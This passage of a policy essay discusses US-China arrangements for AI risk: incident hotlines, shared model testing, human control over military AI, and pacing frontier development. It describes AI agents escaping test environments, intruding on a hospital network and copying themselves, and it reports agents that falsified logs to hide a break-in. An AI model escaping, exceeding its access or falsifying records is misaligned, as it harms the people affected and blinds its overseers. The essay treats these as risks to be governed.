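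Company reporting has to come first because a government can pass on only what it knows. The US and Soviet governments launched their own missiles, so they could easily give notice of launches through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that copying these centres for AI would be pointless unless governments regulate the companies. Some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them voluntarily.

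No US federal law requires such reports, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House's voluntary accord with leading AI companies doesn't require them to notify regulators either. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is developing a reporting system but has no regulatory powers. Beijing has more power over its companies, though it divides that power among several agencies.

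Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but also many trivial ones, while Chan's might delay a warning until patients were in danger. The governments could use both, sending routine notices of any unauthorised access and calling immediately when serious harm is likely.

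Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents. A misunderstanding about such an incident could be disastrous. Al-Sayed points out that American nuclear policy, as set out in 2022, leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

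The nearest precedent is the link between the US State Department's risk reduction centre and Moscow, which the US and Russia extended to cyber crises in 2013, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The same centre could relay messages to Beijing, and specialists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could explain them. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, could supply the technical staff.

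Each office would need someone on duty day and night who could acknowledge a message without asking a superior. A notice would give the affected systems, the times, the network addresses involved and whether the agent was still running. It would not include model secrets or personal data.

### Twenty-four hours at a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, looking for spare computing power. At 2 a.m. local time, early afternoon in Washington, it accidentally shuts down the patient records system. The table shows one way the next day might go.

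| Time since the shutdown | Without a working channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 hours | The hospital switches to paper and diverts ambulances. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States | The hospital does the same, but the Chinese office also sends the server addresses to Washington and asks who was using them |
| 2–6 hours | The company notices that its agent has escaped and debates whether to tell anyone | The company must report the escape within four hours. The American office matches the report to the Chinese query and replies that the government ordered no attack and is investigating |
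| 6–12 hours | Automated Chinese defences disable the rented servers, which other American companies also use. Washington sees a Chinese attack | The company stops the agent and sends technical details that help the hospital search for remaining copies. China holds off on disabling the servers |
| 12–24 hours | Each government briefs its leaders on an apparent attack by the other | The hospital restores its records, and both governments brief their leaders on a probable accident |

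The automated response is based on a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who worries that one country's defensive AI could react to suspicious activity in a way that looks like an attack to the other country. The four-hour deadline is only an illustration. Because it starts when the company notices an escape, it doesn't help if the company fails to notice. The Chinese office must therefore be able to ask questions as well as receive notices.

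Even with the channel, Beijing would struggle to tell an accident from an attack. An American spy agency could rent the same servers, and Washington would probably deny an attack whether or not it had ordered one. The company might not know what had happened either. Sisson notes that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Jiang would therefore let a government send a warning over the hotline before it knew the cause, and say that it was still investigating.

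An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence could help. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. If Washington would deny responsibility after every accident and after 90% of deliberate attacks, a denial lowers that chance only to 28%. Suppose the agent also stops when the company tells it to, and the company's records match the hospital's. If both would happen after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate then falls to about 9%. The technical staff at each end would exchange and judge this kind of evidence.

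Beijing might also fail to answer in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University warns that its leaders "may take days if not longer" to decide on a response. In the hospital case, Beijing could still benefit from reading American messages without replying. But if a Chinese agent entered an American hospital, Washington would need a prompt answer. Xi could authorise the Chinese office in advance to confirm receipt and exchange technical details, leaving only political statements to the leadership. Regular drills would show Washington whether he had done so.

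### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent already expects the two countries to exchange testing methods. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) points out that the two countries don't need shared laws for this. It compares such an exchange to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety, though the nuclear security training centre that the United States and China built near Beijing is a closer precedent.

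Specialists could begin by explaining how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. They could then test the same open-weight model separately. If the American team counted 30 escapes from a restricted computer in 100 attempts and the Chinese team counted five, they could compare procedures to find out why. Neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model.

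The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious body to run the American side of the exchange. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but Delo puts its annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The American nuclear security agency, NNSA, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 (Asia Society).

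*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad. The American centre would therefore have to work with the association's members that test models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese tests cover risks ranging from answers that might harm the country's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and their quality is sometimes unclear. The Shanghai laboratory would be the easier partner because the US government has put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist.

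The two sides would also need a common vocabulary. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which CNCERT and the national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, could be a starting point. It grades risks and covers loss of control and misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

American officials may fear that an exchange would give away too much. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model without access to it, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily take this for an attempt to get American technology. Some tests are also dangerous, because testers checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon need to know what a correct answer looks like. The two sides could avoid the access problem by using a common open-weight model, and they could leave out weapons questions. The exchange would then help more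 with tests for escape and unreliable behaviour than with tests for weapons, at least at first.

### What counts as human involvement?

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen promise doesn't define "major military action" or explain what a human would have to do. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He and Sisson made their proposals in September in a Brookings publication, *Advancing human control of military AI*, writing from Chinese and American perspectives. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang adds that researchers still need to study how armed forces use AI before they can say what such control looks like in practice.

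Sisson's and Jiang's proposals suggest defining a major action by its target instead of the number of weapons involved. Sisson says only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The governments could also count any lethal attack on each other's forces as a major action, which would cover the most likely ways a war over Taiwan would start.

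Human involvement could mean that a named officer with the authority to refuse approves each target after seeing the evidence. The officer would also need enough time, since approving 200 targets in an hour leaves 18 seconds for each. Under this definition, a commander could order an attack on a particular warship and let software steer the missiles. The software would need approval to switch to another ship, whereas the narrowest of Bessent's three versions would let it switch without approval.

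RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) proposes a signed "AI Finding" for any system that helps select lethal targets, modelled on the document an American president must sign before a covert operation. This would make someone clearly responsible, but it would approve a system once rather than each attack, so it could only supplement the definition.

The Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission would have to write and enforce these rules, since the trade negotiators who handle the AI talks don't command any forces. The Lima statement of 2024 is the closest precedent because it names one decision that humans must make.

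A human can formally make a decision that AI has already largely shaped. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information, reinforce their psychological blind spots and speed up a crisis. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

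The rules could therefore require officers to check an AI warning against a source that doesn't depend on AI before acting on it. This would help if the AI reported an attack that wasn't happening, but might not if the officer had only minutes to decide. As with the rest of the promise, each country would have little way to check whether the other was complying.

The definition would also leave out an important Chinese fear. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, some Chinese military researchers worry that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Such an attack would comply fully if an American officer approved every target.

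### Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals

Biological weapons may be the easiest place to start on the misuse of AI by non-state groups. A contributor to ChinaFile suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree to screen synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order would compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer before shipping. This could stop a terrorist regardless of which AI model he had used, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models.

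The governments could also warn each other about particular groups that misuse AI. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026), Chan's proposals include non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of intelligence on threats. For example, if American investigators found a gang using AI to attack banks in both countries, they could send Beijing the gang's network addresses. Chan told China Daily that the two countries don't need broad trust to address such risks.

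Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be the most manageable early subject, because neither government wants these abilities to spread. It considers cyberattacks more sensitive because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure. The US National Nuclear Security Administration could contribute its testing experience, and China's Ministry of Public Security already handles cybercrime. The best precedent is the joint conversion of research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria, because both governments wanted to keep bomb material from terrorists.

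Open-weight releases are harder to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave them out of the talks. That would make the talks easier but wouldn't address one of the main ways terrorists could get a powerful model. Beijing may be more flexible than their proposal suggests. According to Delo, the government has sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to Chinese AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

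The two governments could start by delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models instead of banning it. Each would require its developers to test their most capable models for a few dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. If a model could turn newly published security fixes into attacks, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox browser, software companies might get it 60 days before everyone else, so they could find flaws and speed up their updates. A model that gave serious help with biological weapons would need a stricter rule, because software updates can't protect people from a disease.

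Beijing could object that such a rule would mostly burden Chinese companies and the poorer countries that use their models. Applying the same tests to closed models would make the rule fairer. An American company whose model failed would have to restrict access to it, for example by checking customers' identities. The burden would still be unequal, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after release but can't recall published weights. China could therefore reasonably ask for something in return.

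### Slowing down together

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI development gained support within the industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in July, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators could tell the US government what American companies were doing, which it would need to know before promising anything to Beijing, but they wouldn't limit the pace by themselves.

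The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September dialogue to cover the subject. It suggested that the two governments start by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research.

MIRI, which compiled the Chinese statements mentioned earlier, wants much stricter limits. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips and check what they were computing, and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer. For frontier companies, this would be closer to a halt than a slowdown. The 120-megawatt data centre in the earlier verification example could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than nine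 hours.

AI would still improve under a higher ceiling because developers would keep finding more efficient algorithms. The nearest precedent is the SALT I freeze, which limited missile launchers while warheads multiplied. The ceiling would also require a body to inspect data centres in both countries, and no such body exists.

Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and his administration has attacked "doomerism" and proposals for "globalist governance", according to Al-Sayed. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA). Trump could veto such a law even after the Democrats take over in January.

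Beijing argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it would probably reject a freeze on each country's total compute. An equal ceiling on each training run would suit China better. Suppose the largest American company could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the largest Chinese company could use 10²⁶. A ceiling of 10²⁶ would force the American company to cut its planned run by four-fifths without affecting the Chinese company's. But Trump would find the terms that reassure Beijing the hardest to accept, unless he came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead. Chan calls a grand bargain or arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

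Trump and Xi could instead agree in advance on which test results would lead them to discuss a pause. One such result might be a model repeatedly escaping from a secure test environment and copying itself to other computers. Neither country would have to slow down now, and their specialists could work out the tests together using open-weight models. But each government would rely on the other to admit that a secret model had produced such a result, even though admitting it might mean giving up a lead.
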